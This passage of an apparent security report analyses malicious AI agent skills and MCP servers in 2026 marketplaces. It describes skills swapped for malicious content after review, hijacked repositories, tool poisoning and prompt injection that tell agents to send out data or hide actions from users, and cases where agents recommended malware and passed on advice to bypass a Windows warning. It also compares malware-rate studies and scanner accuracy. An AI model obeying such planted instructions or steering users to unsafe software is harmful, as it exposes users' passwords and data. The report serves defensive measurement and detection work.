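An install did not necessarily lead to theft either, because the agent still had to open the guide and follow it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives the 1.7 million as downloads in its headline, next to the word "victims", so the figure is easy to misread.

The clean period lasted only six days. On 11 July, the marketplace's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installs across six skills in the family, a small fraction of the final total. Most installs probably came after the change, when the list was attracting new users to the skills. Users who had installed the clean files were at risk from the new guide only if they updated their copies.

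Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but users had to delete the copies on their own computers. Outsiders can check most of this account. Zenity Labs published the identifiers of the code changes, file fingerprints and a full list of the locations searched, and an Internet Archive capture shows the skills on the trending list.

A skill can become malicious without any change to its files. In June 2026, AIR, a security company, published a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions. After the skill passed the marketplaces' checks and AIR advertised it, AIR replaced the content at that address. AIR says the skill reached more than 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the experiment's public records on GitHub, including the request to add the skill, the review and the file.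 Those records can confirm the method but not the number of agents. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figures for the skill's reach come only from AIR, which was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills.

### A skill whose source changes hands

Many marketplaces link to a skill's GitHub repository instead of storing its files. If the repository's owner changes their GitHub username, an attacker can register the old username, create a repository with the original name and serve every later download. The marketplace page still shows the same description and install count.

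CraftedSignal (2026) reports that researchers found 121 skills pointing to seven repositories that an attacker could take over in this way. The most popular skill had more than 2,000 downloads. These skills were open to hijacking, which doesn't mean anyone had hijacked them.

AIR reports much larger numbers for what it calls SkillJacking. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the company found 925 skills in active use that someone had hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. The same article describes the research as a demonstration by AIR, so it is unclear whether criminals already controlled all 925 skills or whether AIR showed that they could have.

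Koi's list of names let other people look up each skill, but Help Net Security's report on SkillJacking doesn't list the skills or explain how AIR counted agents. Marketplace counters record installs, as the Paperclip case shows, so turning those counts into a number of agents requires an assumption about how often each agent installs the same skill. The attack method is credible because renamed accounts are a known weakness, but the 134,000 figure is best treated as an estimate by AIR, which also sells a marketplace meant to prevent such attacks.

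In a campaign that AIR described on 27 November, attackers used borrowed, fake and stolen reputations to spread malicious skills. They imitated popular skills, advertised the copies as enhanced versions and kept the original functions working while malware searched Windows computers for passwords. *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (IT之家, 2026) reports 487 affected repositories. Of these, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills, often made by pressing a button on GitHub, and 51 belonged to a fake version of a video game. Only 20 were legitimate developers' repositories that the attackers had broken into.

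Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR suspects the attackers inflated the number. One of the skills had passed three automated checks and was still on skills.sh on 26 November.

### Fake MCP servers

The FakeGit campaign, which peaked in April 2026, used both skills and MCP servers as bait. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the business web browser company Island, identified about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers for connecting to services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Docker.

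A typical repository contained a copied project, a convincing README file and an archive to download. The archive held SmartLoader, a program that installed another, StealC, to steal passwords and active login sessions. The promised MCP server didn't have to work, because the theft began when the user ran the download. Afterwards, the user has to end all active sessions as well as change passwords, because a thief with an active session is already logged in.

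The repositories also appeared more than 600 times in public registries of MCP servers and skills, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). Some registries automatically copied the README, including its link to the malware. One repository imitated a project with more than 67,000 stars but had only 63. A careful visitor could have noticed the difference, but 63 stars may look respectable to someone who doesn't know the original.

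Island tested whether agents would find these repositories on their own. When the researchers asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. When asked for a skill for writing film-style prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also gave the malicious one's installation steps, including the advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it looked more closely and refused to recommend the malicious repository. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, so it's unclear how often agents make such mistakes.

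Files in the campaign's roughly 200 repositories were downloaded more than 14 million times, but most of those repositories were unrelated to AI agents. The number of downloads that involved a fake MCP server is unknown. Island published a list of repositories and file fingerprints, so others can confirm that the malware was there.

A hostile MCP server can still work. Its author can put instructions for the model in a tool's description, a method called tool poisoning. Ox Security, which sells software for securing code, examined 542,207 packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained tool poisoning or prompt injection, and 16% ran code during installation or loading.

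Ox Security also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on computers their publishers controlled. Users of such a server can't inspect the code it runs, and the publisher can change that code without sending them an update. But according to the same report, 82%, presumably of the flagged servers, were already malicious in the first version Ox Security saw.

### What the instruction file adds to older risks

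Attackers already use most of these methods in package registries and browser-extension stores, where they imitate popular names, copy working products, buy or steal reputations, and turn harmless software malicious once it has users. Palmer (2026), reporting on the security company ESET in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, makes the same comparison with browser extensions and mobile apps. ESET considers the danger greater with agents because they act more independently.

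Red Hat (2026) describes a chain of trust in Claude Code plugins, where a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, much as a direct dependency brings in transitive ones. In a plugin, however, the later links may be instructions or outside services that no package manager lists.

Someone who wants to publish a malicious browser extension has to program it, but a harmful skill can consist of a few paragraphs of text in a SKILL.md file. Liu and colleagues compare the effort to writing a phishing e-mail. An agent may obey an instruction to hide something from the user, which a human reader would find suspicious.

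Ox Security's figures fit this explanation. Of the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% had instructions for agents to send data out, and none ran code during installation or loading. Installing a skill usually means copying a folder, so attackers who would put an install script into an npm package have to wait for the agent to use the skill.

Plain text helps defenders because people can read it. Liu and colleagues found disguised code in only 15 of the 157 malicious skills. A user who read every file in the folder, including the secondary guides, would have had a fair chance of noticing the hidden e-mail recipient or the strange installation command. Few users do this, and the agent can install a skill within seconds.

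Liu and colleagues also argue that malicious skills reached in three months a level of sophistication that took browser extensions years. They base this on 122 of the 157 skills falling into the middle of three sophistication levels. But the publisher with 85 nearly identical skills probably supplied most of those 122, so the finding may reflect that publisher more than the whole market.

The Paperclip case allows a more direct comparison because the same attacker used very similar malware on PyPI and skills.sh. Researchers spotted the first PyPI package in under two hours on 13 July and the second within an hour on 20 July, although both projects recorded downloads until 26 July. The malicious skills stayed available on skills.sh for about three weeks and were listed as trending for part of that time.

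## Reported malware rates in skill marketplaces

Published estimates of how many marketplace skills are malicious range from under 0.1% to about 20% of the skills each team examined. They differ so widely because the teams looked at different marketplaces in different weeks and required different evidence to call a skill malicious.

The highest figures are for ClawHub during ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread password stealers through fake installation steps. Koi judged 341 of 2,857 skills malicious. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) reports that around 17% of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco put the number of malicious skills at over 800 in March, or roughly 20% of ClawHub.

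Two other audits of ClawHub from about the same time found far less malware. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills. *ClawdPwned*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, identified 49 skills as likely malicious.

The lowest rates come from academic scans of several marketplaces at once. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 150,108 skills with a program that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, scripts and settings. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) covered 134,934 skills, using a small language model to pick out the five passages of each skill that drew most of its attention and a larger model to judge them.

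| Study | Date | Marketplace | Examined | Malicious | Rate | Evidence of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9%† | A researcher checked every finding |
| Bitdefender | February 2026 | ClawHub | – | – | about 17% | Not stated |
| Cisco, cited by Ou and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub | – | over 800 | about 20% | Not stated |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9%† | Manual review of some flagged skills |
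| *ClawdPwned* | early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9%† | Assessment against a standard list of risks for language models |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Behaviour in a container, then two reviewers |
| Wang and colleagues | about March 2026 | seven marketplaces | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27%† | Manual review of all 620 flagged skills |
| Etteib and colleagues | 2026 | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | 134,934 | 82 hidden, 131 in all | 0.06%†, 0.10%† | Two reviewers, for a sample of 359 flagged skills |

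† Calculated from the study's counts, not stated in the study.

### The counts behind the percentages

Snyk's 1.9% is a minimum because its researchers did not have time to review by hand every skill their scanner flagged. The scanner found a critical issue (suspected prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) in 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%), so the true share of malicious skills could be anywhere from 1.9% to about 13%. The 3,984 are all the skills ClawHub had hosted by 3 February, including those it had since deleted. If Koi's 341 malicious skills were all among them, the share would be at least 8.6%.

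The total of 3,984 skills may include some from outside ClawHub, since the summary describes them as coming from "major marketplaces" and the team also scanned the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. If the total includes those 100, removing them raises the ClawHub rate only to 2.0%.

In its technical report on the same scan, Snyk counted 1,467 skills with at least one issue of any severity, or 36.8% of those scanned. Such issues include reading public web pages and having access to a bank account, which many legitimate skills do. This larger number has caused more confusion because the headline of Snyk's own blog post described it as a count of malicious payloads, and Wang and colleagues cite Snyk for the same claim.

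Bitdefender doesn't give the total number of skills behind its 17% figure, but we can roughly check it against a second Bitdefender publication. *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks* (2026) reports almost 900 malicious skills, "nearly 20%" of the registry, and elsewhere mentions more than 800 malicious skills and a registry of about 5,000. Those counts are 16% to 18% of 5,000, so the 17% and 20% figures probably describe much the same set of skills. The researchers closely examined about 400 skills, or 8% of the registry, and the rest of the count apparently depends on the company's automated checker.

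Cisco's figure of 20% was out of date by March. Its count of 800 skills would be a fifth of a registry of about 4,000, a size ClawHub passed in early February. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that ClawHub offered 18,412 skills on 9 March, and 800 of those would be 4.3%. Cisco's count and percentage are both so close to Bitdefender's that Cisco may have been repeating an earlier count, so they add little independent support for a rate of 20%.

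The low count in *ClawdPwned* is harder to explain. Its sample was almost as large as Koi's, and the 141,000 GitHub stars it gives for OpenClaw suggest a date around the beginning of February. Yet it reports only 49 malicious skills, a seventh as many as Koi. The audit may have overlooked most of ClawHavoc, or ClawHub may already have deleted many of the campaign's skills. The abstract also gives percentages for the attack types among malicious skills, such as 92.4% for disclosure of sensitive information. None of these percentages matches a whole number of skills out of 49, so they probably describe a different set.

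### Koi's count without ClawHavoc

Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to one campaign. Without those 335, both the malicious skills and the total shrink:

$$\frac{341 - 335}{2857 - 335} = \frac{6}{2522} \approx 0.24\%$$

One group of attackers accounts for almost all of the difference between the 11.9% rate and the academic rates. Excluding that group leaves a rate of 0.24%, close to the 0.27% that Wang and colleagues found across seven marketplaces.

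Some of the six remaining skills may also belong to the campaign. Three of them, which asked users to install a fake login tool, fetched their Mac malware from the same server as ClawHavoc. Bitdefender names one of the three, bybit-agent, as an example of the campaign. Excluding all three leaves 3 malicious skills out of 2,519, or 0.12%. Counts this small are also very sensitive to chance. Finding six malicious skills in a sample of 2,522 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

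For a fair comparison, the other studies need the same adjustment. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Excluding that publisher's skills leaves 72 confirmed malicious skills out of 98,295, or 0.07%. Koi's adjusted rate is about three times as high, whereas the original rates differed by a factor of 75.

The 11.9% figure still describes a real risk, since the 335 skills were on ClawHub and anyone browsing it that week could have installed them. But it covers one marketplace during one attack, and it is weak evidence of how many people publish malicious skills. Bitdefender traced the malicious content it found on ClawHub to 14 accounts, one of which had uploaded 354 packages. The rate could have doubled within days if one more person had uploaded skills with a script, or fallen by a third if one account had been banned.

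### Repeated listings

Mass uploading also creates many listings with the same files. To build a test set, Wang and colleagues recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive. Only 100 remained after they removed exact copies, so each distinct malicious skill had about six listings on average. Ordinary skills have far fewer copies. Removing duplicates from the same team's collection of 164,778 entries from seven marketplaces left 150,108, a drop of 9%.

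Removing duplicates therefore lowers a malware rate sharply. If the 341 malicious skills Koi found contained copies in the same proportion, only about 57 would be distinct. Assuming for simplicity that all the harmless skills were unique, the rate would fall from 11.9% to 2.2%.

Whether to count copies of a malicious skill separately depends on the purpose of the count. Every listing matters for measuring users' exposure, because a person who searches ClawHub for a finance skill and finds 24 versions of a malicious one has 24 chances to choose it by mistake. Copies should count once when estimating how many different attacks a scanner has to recognize. The studies don't follow a common rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ignored repeated versions of a skill but counted it again if someone republished it under another name or account. Removing exact copies still leaves skills that differ by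 only a few words, such as the 85 brand imitations, which share a template.

### Growth and removals on ClawHub

ClawHub grew so quickly that a malware rate could be out of date within a week. According to Snyk, daily skill submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. When Koi updated its audit on 16 February, it had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills in total. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled since the first audit, but their share had fallen to 7.7%. About 6% of the roughly 7,800 skills added between the two audits were malicious.

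The 7.7% may overstate the share of available skills that were malicious. Koi's 824 appears to be a running total that includes skills ClawHub had already deleted, whereas 10,700 is the size of the marketplace on that date.

Wang and colleagues later collected 37,858 skills from ClawHub and confirmed only 230 (0.61%) as malicious. The rate fell partly because ClawHub grew. If all 824 malicious skills that Koi found had still been there, they would have made up 2.2% of the larger collection. Removals probably explain much of the rest of the fall. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

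Malware rates depend on when a marketplace is scanned, because a scan during an attack picks up what the attackers uploaded and a later one finds only what the cleanup missed. Snyk's study used a historical copy of ClawHub that included skills the marketplace had already deleted, so its rate is closer to a measure of uploads. Only 8 of the 76 skills it confirmed as malicious were still available when the report came out, which would be about 0.2% of the 3,984 skills in the study.

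### Differences between marketplaces

Wang and colleagues applied one method to seven marketplaces, so their results show how much the choice of marketplace matters.

| Marketplace | Skills collected | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 252 | 230 | 0.61%† |
| skills.rest | 9,643 | 112 | 58 | 0.60%† |
| SkillsMP (skillsmp.com) | 11,064 | 58 | 35 | 0.32%† |
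| Smithery | 10,598 | 39 | 20 | 0.19%† |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 51 | 25 | 0.08%† |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 97 | 25 | 0.07%† |
| skills.sh | 30,789 | 11 | 7 | 0.02%† |

† Calculated from the study's counts, before the removal of duplicates.

The malware rate on ClawHub is about 27 times the rate on skills.sh. ClawHub makes up 23% of the collected skills but 58% of the confirmed malware. A study that covers mostly ClawHub will therefore report a higher rate than one that covers mostly skills.sh, even if both are done equally carefully.

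But results for the same marketplace can differ almost as much. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 malicious skills out of 25,187 in January, or 0.08%. Wang and colleagues confirmed 58 out of 9,643, about seven times that rate. On ClawHub, Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 out of 30,228, or 0.16%, roughly a quarter of the rate in the table. The sevenfold difference on skills.rest within a few months suggests that the studies' methods detect different things, although attackers may also have moved between sites in the meantime, and the samples may have covered different parts of each site.

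### What the teams counted as malicious

Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills, and their results show how much the malware rate depends on the definition of malware. They classified 82 as hidden malicious skills, which pretend to be useful, and 49 as openly malicious. Another 80 were security testing tools that an attacker could also use, and 27 were false alarms. The two reviewers did not agree on the remaining 121, a third of the sample.

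| Definition | Skills | Share of 134,934 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden malicious skills only | 82 | 0.06%† |
| All confirmed malicious skills | 131 | 0.10%† |
| Confirmed and disputed skills | 252 | 0.19%† |
| Everything except false alarms | 332 | 0.25%† |

† Calculated from the study's counts.

A single review can thus support malware rates that differ by a factor of four, depending on the definition. The narrowest definition is probably the most useful for an ordinary user, because few users would install an openly malicious skill by mistake. Such skills have words such as "stealer" in their titles, and Etteib and colleagues suspect that people published them for testing. A harmless-looking skill could still tell an agent to fetch one.

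Other studies use different criteria for malware. *ClawdPwned* includes a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases automatically. This design is dangerous, but it may be exactly what the skill advertises. The audit also lists a skill that uses several accounts to manipulate Reddit votes, which harms other people more than the user who installs it.

Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that use agents against their owners' interests without installing malware in the usual sense, so they would fit poorly into a count of password stealers. One gave financial advice and sent users to products through links that earned its author a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

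### Malicious skills that the tests missed

Liu and colleagues describe their 157 cases as a lower bound. They ran suspicious skills for at most 60 seconds, and a skill that waits for a certain date or codeword would have done nothing in that time. To see what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious. About 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 93.2% contained "dormant triggers".

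If 1.9% of all 4,130 were attacks, that would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the overall rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. If every dormant trigger were malicious too, the rate would be about 4%. That is much too high as a best guess, since a dormant trigger may just be code that runs under certain conditions, as much legitimate code does. But it shows how heavily the 0.16% depends on requiring visible bad behaviour within a minute. The review also left out the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

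Wang and colleagues tried to reuse these cases but could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, because many repositories had disappeared. When they ran the published detection software on those 57, it identified 6. The repositories may have changed since January, so this doesn't refute the original findings, which two people had checked, but it does make them harder for anyone else to verify.

The same software found only 9 of the 100 distinct malicious skills from ClawHub in the team's test set. One likely reason is that ClawHavoc's malware ran only after someone followed the fake installation steps, which may never happen in an automated test. If the software missed the same share of malware on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the true rate there would be about 1.8%. This figure is only an illustration, because the attacks on those sites were different.

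MALSKILLS did much better on the test set, where it found 92 of the 100 attacks. Others had already discovered these attacks, however, and new ones may be less obvious. The cases it missed included skills that persuade the user through plain documentation and contain no clearly dangerous operation. Reviewers manually checked all 620 flagged skills, so the count of 400 probably includes few false alarms, though the marketplaces had not yet confirmed the findings.

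Etteib and colleagues set a high detection threshold because people had to review every alarm. In their laboratory test, the same settings caught 11 of 21 skills with planted instructions. They also searched mainly for malicious instructions, not malicious code. The true rate could easily be twice their 0.10%.

The errors in the academic studies mostly lead to undercounting, because reviewers removed false alarms but could not add malware that the software never flagged. For marketplaces outside a major campaign, a true rate of a few tenths of a percent seems more likely than 0.06%, and 1% or 2% is hard to rule out.

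### Vulnerability rates and scanner flags

Some of the most widely quoted percentages measure security flaws, which can be honest mistakes, rather than malware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, and Holzbauer and colleagues cite another study that found critical flaws in 9% of 40,285 skills from skills.sh.

The highest reported rates come from the marketplaces' own scanners. In March 2026, they marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. ClawHub uses two scanners, one of which flagged 36.2% of skills and the other 41.9%, so the 46.8% presumably counts every skill flagged by at least one. When real malware is rare, most flags will be false alarms even if a scanner is fairly accurate.

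The scanners also differ in which skills they flag. Five of them had checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%). The rate therefore depends heavily on how many scanners have to agree.

### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they examine each skill in isolation. For example, a skill that reads cloud passwords and connects to a server looks suspicious by itself, but users would expect this behaviour if the skill belongs to a large project for managing cloud servers.

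To test this, they collected 238,180 unique skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They selected skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged with high or critical severity and that their own scanner, which used the language model GPT-5.3, had also flagged. This gave 8,153 combinations of a skill and a repository, since one skill can appear in several repositories. They excluded skills from ClawHub, which stores skills itself and doesn't link them to a repository, and skills at the top level of a repository with no surrounding project. They drew 3,000 of the rest at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

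A language model then compared each skill with its repository. It read up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the README, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill and the project dealt with the same subject, whether their code was similar, and whether the repository as a whole looked malicious. These judgments made up 70% of a score from 0 to 100. The rest came from facts about the repository, such as its age, activity and number of stars.

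The skill's subject matched its repository's at least moderately well in 72% of cases, and the code showed medium or high similarity in 38.5%. Of the 2,887 combinations of skill and repository, 121 (4.2%) scored below 40, which indicates a weak connection or an immature project. Fifteen of the 2,887 (0.52%) remained suspicious because the skill fitted its repository, but the repository itself looked suspicious and was not a security tool.

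The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. If that share held for all 8,153 flagged combinations, about 42 would be suspicious, or roughly 0.02% of the 221,000 skills collected outside ClawHub. This rate is about the same as the one Wang and colleagues found on skills.sh, but well below the overall rate in any of the other studies.

This estimate is probably too low, because the method counts doubtful skills as benign when their repositories look coherent. An attacker can copy a legitimate project and change one file, as happened with Paperclip, and the copied skill will still match the rest of its repository. The model would also miss harmful code in a fourth file or after line 100. The study excluded ClawHub, the marketplace with the most known malware.

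As a check, two researchers independently inspected 20 randomly chosen repositories, of which 18 were still available. Both judged all 18 harmless. This supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but a sample this small is also consistent with 15% of the flagged repositories being malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues describe the score as an aid to interpretation, not a verdict on whether a skill is malicious.

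### From a rate to one user's risk

Suppose that a user picks skills at random from a marketplace where a share $p$ is malicious. Each pick is harmless with probability $1 - p$. If the picks are independent, all $n$ of them are harmless with probability $(1 - p)^n$, so the chance of installing at least one malicious skill is

$$R = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At Koi's rate, ten installs give $1 - 0.881^{10}$, or about 72%. At the rate that Liu and colleagues found, the result is 1.6%.

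| Rate used | 1 install | 10 installs | 50 installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, with ClawHavoc | 11.9%† | 72%† | 99.8%† |
| *ClawdPwned* | 1.9%† | 18%† | 62%† |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.27%† | 2.6%† | 12%† |
| Koi, without ClawHavoc | 0.24%† | 2.4%† | 11%† |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.16% | 1.6%† | 7.7%† |

† Calculated from the study's counts.

The chance of having installed at least one malicious skill passes 50% with the sixth install at Koi's rate, and with the 434th at the rate from Liu and colleagues. Even a low rate adds up for a company whose employees install hundreds of skills between them, since one stolen password may be enough to put the whole company at risk.

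The formula gives the chance of installing a malicious skill. The chance of harm is lower, because many malicious skills do nothing until the user or the agent follows their instructions.

It also assumes that people pick skills at random, but they look for ones they need, which concentrates the risk on certain groups, such as cryptocurrency traders. Of the malicious skills Koi found, 163 dealt with cryptocurrency or Polymarket. If such skills made up 10% of ClawHub at the time (an invented figure), 57% of them would have been malicious, compared with 7% of all other skills.

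People also tend to choose popular skills, which may be safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, though with a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The effect is weaker in scanner results. Holzbauer and colleagues report that at least one scanner flagged 16.2% of the skills on skills.sh with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19.3% of all skills there.

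However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with considerable download counts, which publishers can inflate. The marketplace skills.sh lists a skill when somebody installs it with the site's command-line tool and usage reporting is on, so an attacker can get a skill listed by installing it, without submitting it.

A better measure of users' exposure would give each skill a weight according to how often people install it. If $d_i$ is the number of installs of skill $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a malicious skill and 0 for a harmless one, the install-weighted rate is

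$$p_w = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, m_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

The percentage of installs that are malicious can differ greatly from the percentage of listings that are. In a hypothetical marketplace with 1,000 skills, 100 are malicious and have 10 installs each, while the 900 harmless ones have 1,000 each, so 10% of listings are malicious but only 0.1% of installs are. In a second hypothetical marketplace of the same size, the only malicious skill reached the trending list and has 300,000 installs, while the other 999 skills have 1,000 each, so 0.1% of listings but 23% of installs are malicious.

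ClawHub in February may have resembled the first marketplace, with hundreds of nearly identical listings that few people opened. Skills.sh in July, when the Paperclip copies were trending, may have been closer to the second. None of the eight studies in the first table calculates an install-weighted rate, so the marketplace with the lowest share of malicious listings may have exposed more people than the one with the highest.

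Calculating such a rate would require correcting the public install counts to exclude automated and repeated installs and to include only those made while the skill was malicious. The marketplace operator has the records to do this, but outside researchers usually don't.

### Comparison with other software stores

None of these studies gives a comparable rate for npm, PyPI or browser extensions, so we can't tell from them whether 0.2% or 10% is unusual for an open marketplace. The nearest figure is for OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues that found policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 GPTs (0.27%).

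This happens to equal the rate from the scan of seven skill marketplaces, but the two figures measure different things. Policy violations include generating harmful content, which is not malware. A custom GPT also runs on OpenAI's servers and can't search its user's computer for passwords as a skill can, so the same number of bad custom GPTs would do less damage.

Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI reached users.

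## Scanning skills before listing or installation

At a malware rate of 0.16%, a reviewer would have to read about 600 skills to find one malicious skill, so marketplaces leave most of the screening to software. A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a scanner, since one that flags every skill has a perfect detection rate.

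### Signatures, rules and language models

The oldest kind of check looks for known malware by computing a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and looking it up in a database. VirusTotal also runs files past about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones. Such checks rarely flag harmless files, but they mostly find what somebody has already identified, and no virus signature matches an English sentence that tells an agent to forward the user's e-mail.

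Pattern and code rules instead look for suspicious features, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Simple rules search the text for fixed expressions. More complex rules parse the code and check whether a value from a password file later reaches a network connection. Rules are fast, and a developer can see which line triggered a rule. However, they can't determine whether an action suits the skill's purpose.

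A language model can take a skill's purpose into account because it reads the instructions and the scripts together. VirusTotal uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to analyse a whole skill, starting with SKILL.md and then the files it refers to. A model may flag a calendar skill that opens a cryptocurrency wallet, because a calendar has no need for one. It may also wrongly flag an unusual but legitimate skill, and its verdict can change between runs.

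### What ClawHub added

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in early February 2026, according to *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026). According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each new skill into an archive, computes its hash and looks for an existing verdict. If there is none, it uploads the archive for antivirus engines and a language model to examine. ClawHub then approves benign skills automatically, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw calls the scanning "not a silver bullet" and tells users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

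ClawHub also added ClawScan, which gives each skill a final verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawScan worked on 31 May. It combined results from VirusTotal, static rules and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model to look for excessive powers and poor disclosure. ClawScan also considered the skill's origin and moderation history. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts. Of 67,453 skills, ClawScan rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

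Neither of the last two figures is a malware rate. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. This category includes a television remote control, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that could receive commands through channels it had not clearly disclosed. The "malicious" group includes a tool that openly helps agents get past websites' bot detection and harms those websites more than the person who installs it.

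The three scanners seldom flagged the same skills.

| Scanner | Flagged, of all skills | Flagged, of the 206 rated malicious |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 72.8% |
| Static rules | 6.57% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that a marketplace needs several. This is plausible, since antivirus engines concentrate on bundled files and SkillSpector on instructions and permissions. But ClawScan received the scanners' results before producing its verdict, so its agreement with VirusTotal isn't independent evidence that VirusTotal was right. The published labels are automated verdicts, and there are no human judgments to check them against.

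VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main defences when Unit 42 found the five unblocked malicious skills there between February and May 2026. Two were presented as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same kind of fake installation step as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A signature check can easily miss a new program, but more than 300 examples of the lure were known by then, and a rule or a language model could have recognized it.

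The security company JFrog had publicly described a third skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean verdict from VirusTotal. The other two were the affiliate-link and cryptocurrency-pooling schemes, which contained nothing that antivirus engines could recognize. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases show that screening failed but not how often.

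### How scanners scored on MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Real marketplaces were the source of 703 of the malicious skills. The researchers started from public reports, searched for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted files from repository histories. Two of the researchers then checked every skill by hand.

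These 703 skills cover few kinds of attack. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.3% rely on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent must install. Only 12 try to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. A scanner that recognized only fake prerequisites could therefore score above 80% on this set.

To cover more types, the researchers had a language model write new malicious skills. They defined 108 combinations of where the attack is located, what it does and how it is inserted, and based the samples on known malicious Python packages, collections of prompt injections and ordinary skills. An agent ran each candidate in a container while software recorded its file, process and network activity. A candidate entered the benchmark only if a recorded event or a second language model confirmed the intended behaviour. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The remaining 27 malicious samples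 came from scanners' own test suites.

The check was looser for prompt injection, where a sample also passed if the agent noticed the planted instruction and refused it. Some of these samples may be easier to detect than working attacks.

The table gives seven of the 12 configurations. The other five detected between 8.7% and 44.6% of the malicious skills.

| Scanner | Method | Detected, all malicious skills | Detected, real ones only | False alarms among 4,000 |
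|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | – | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
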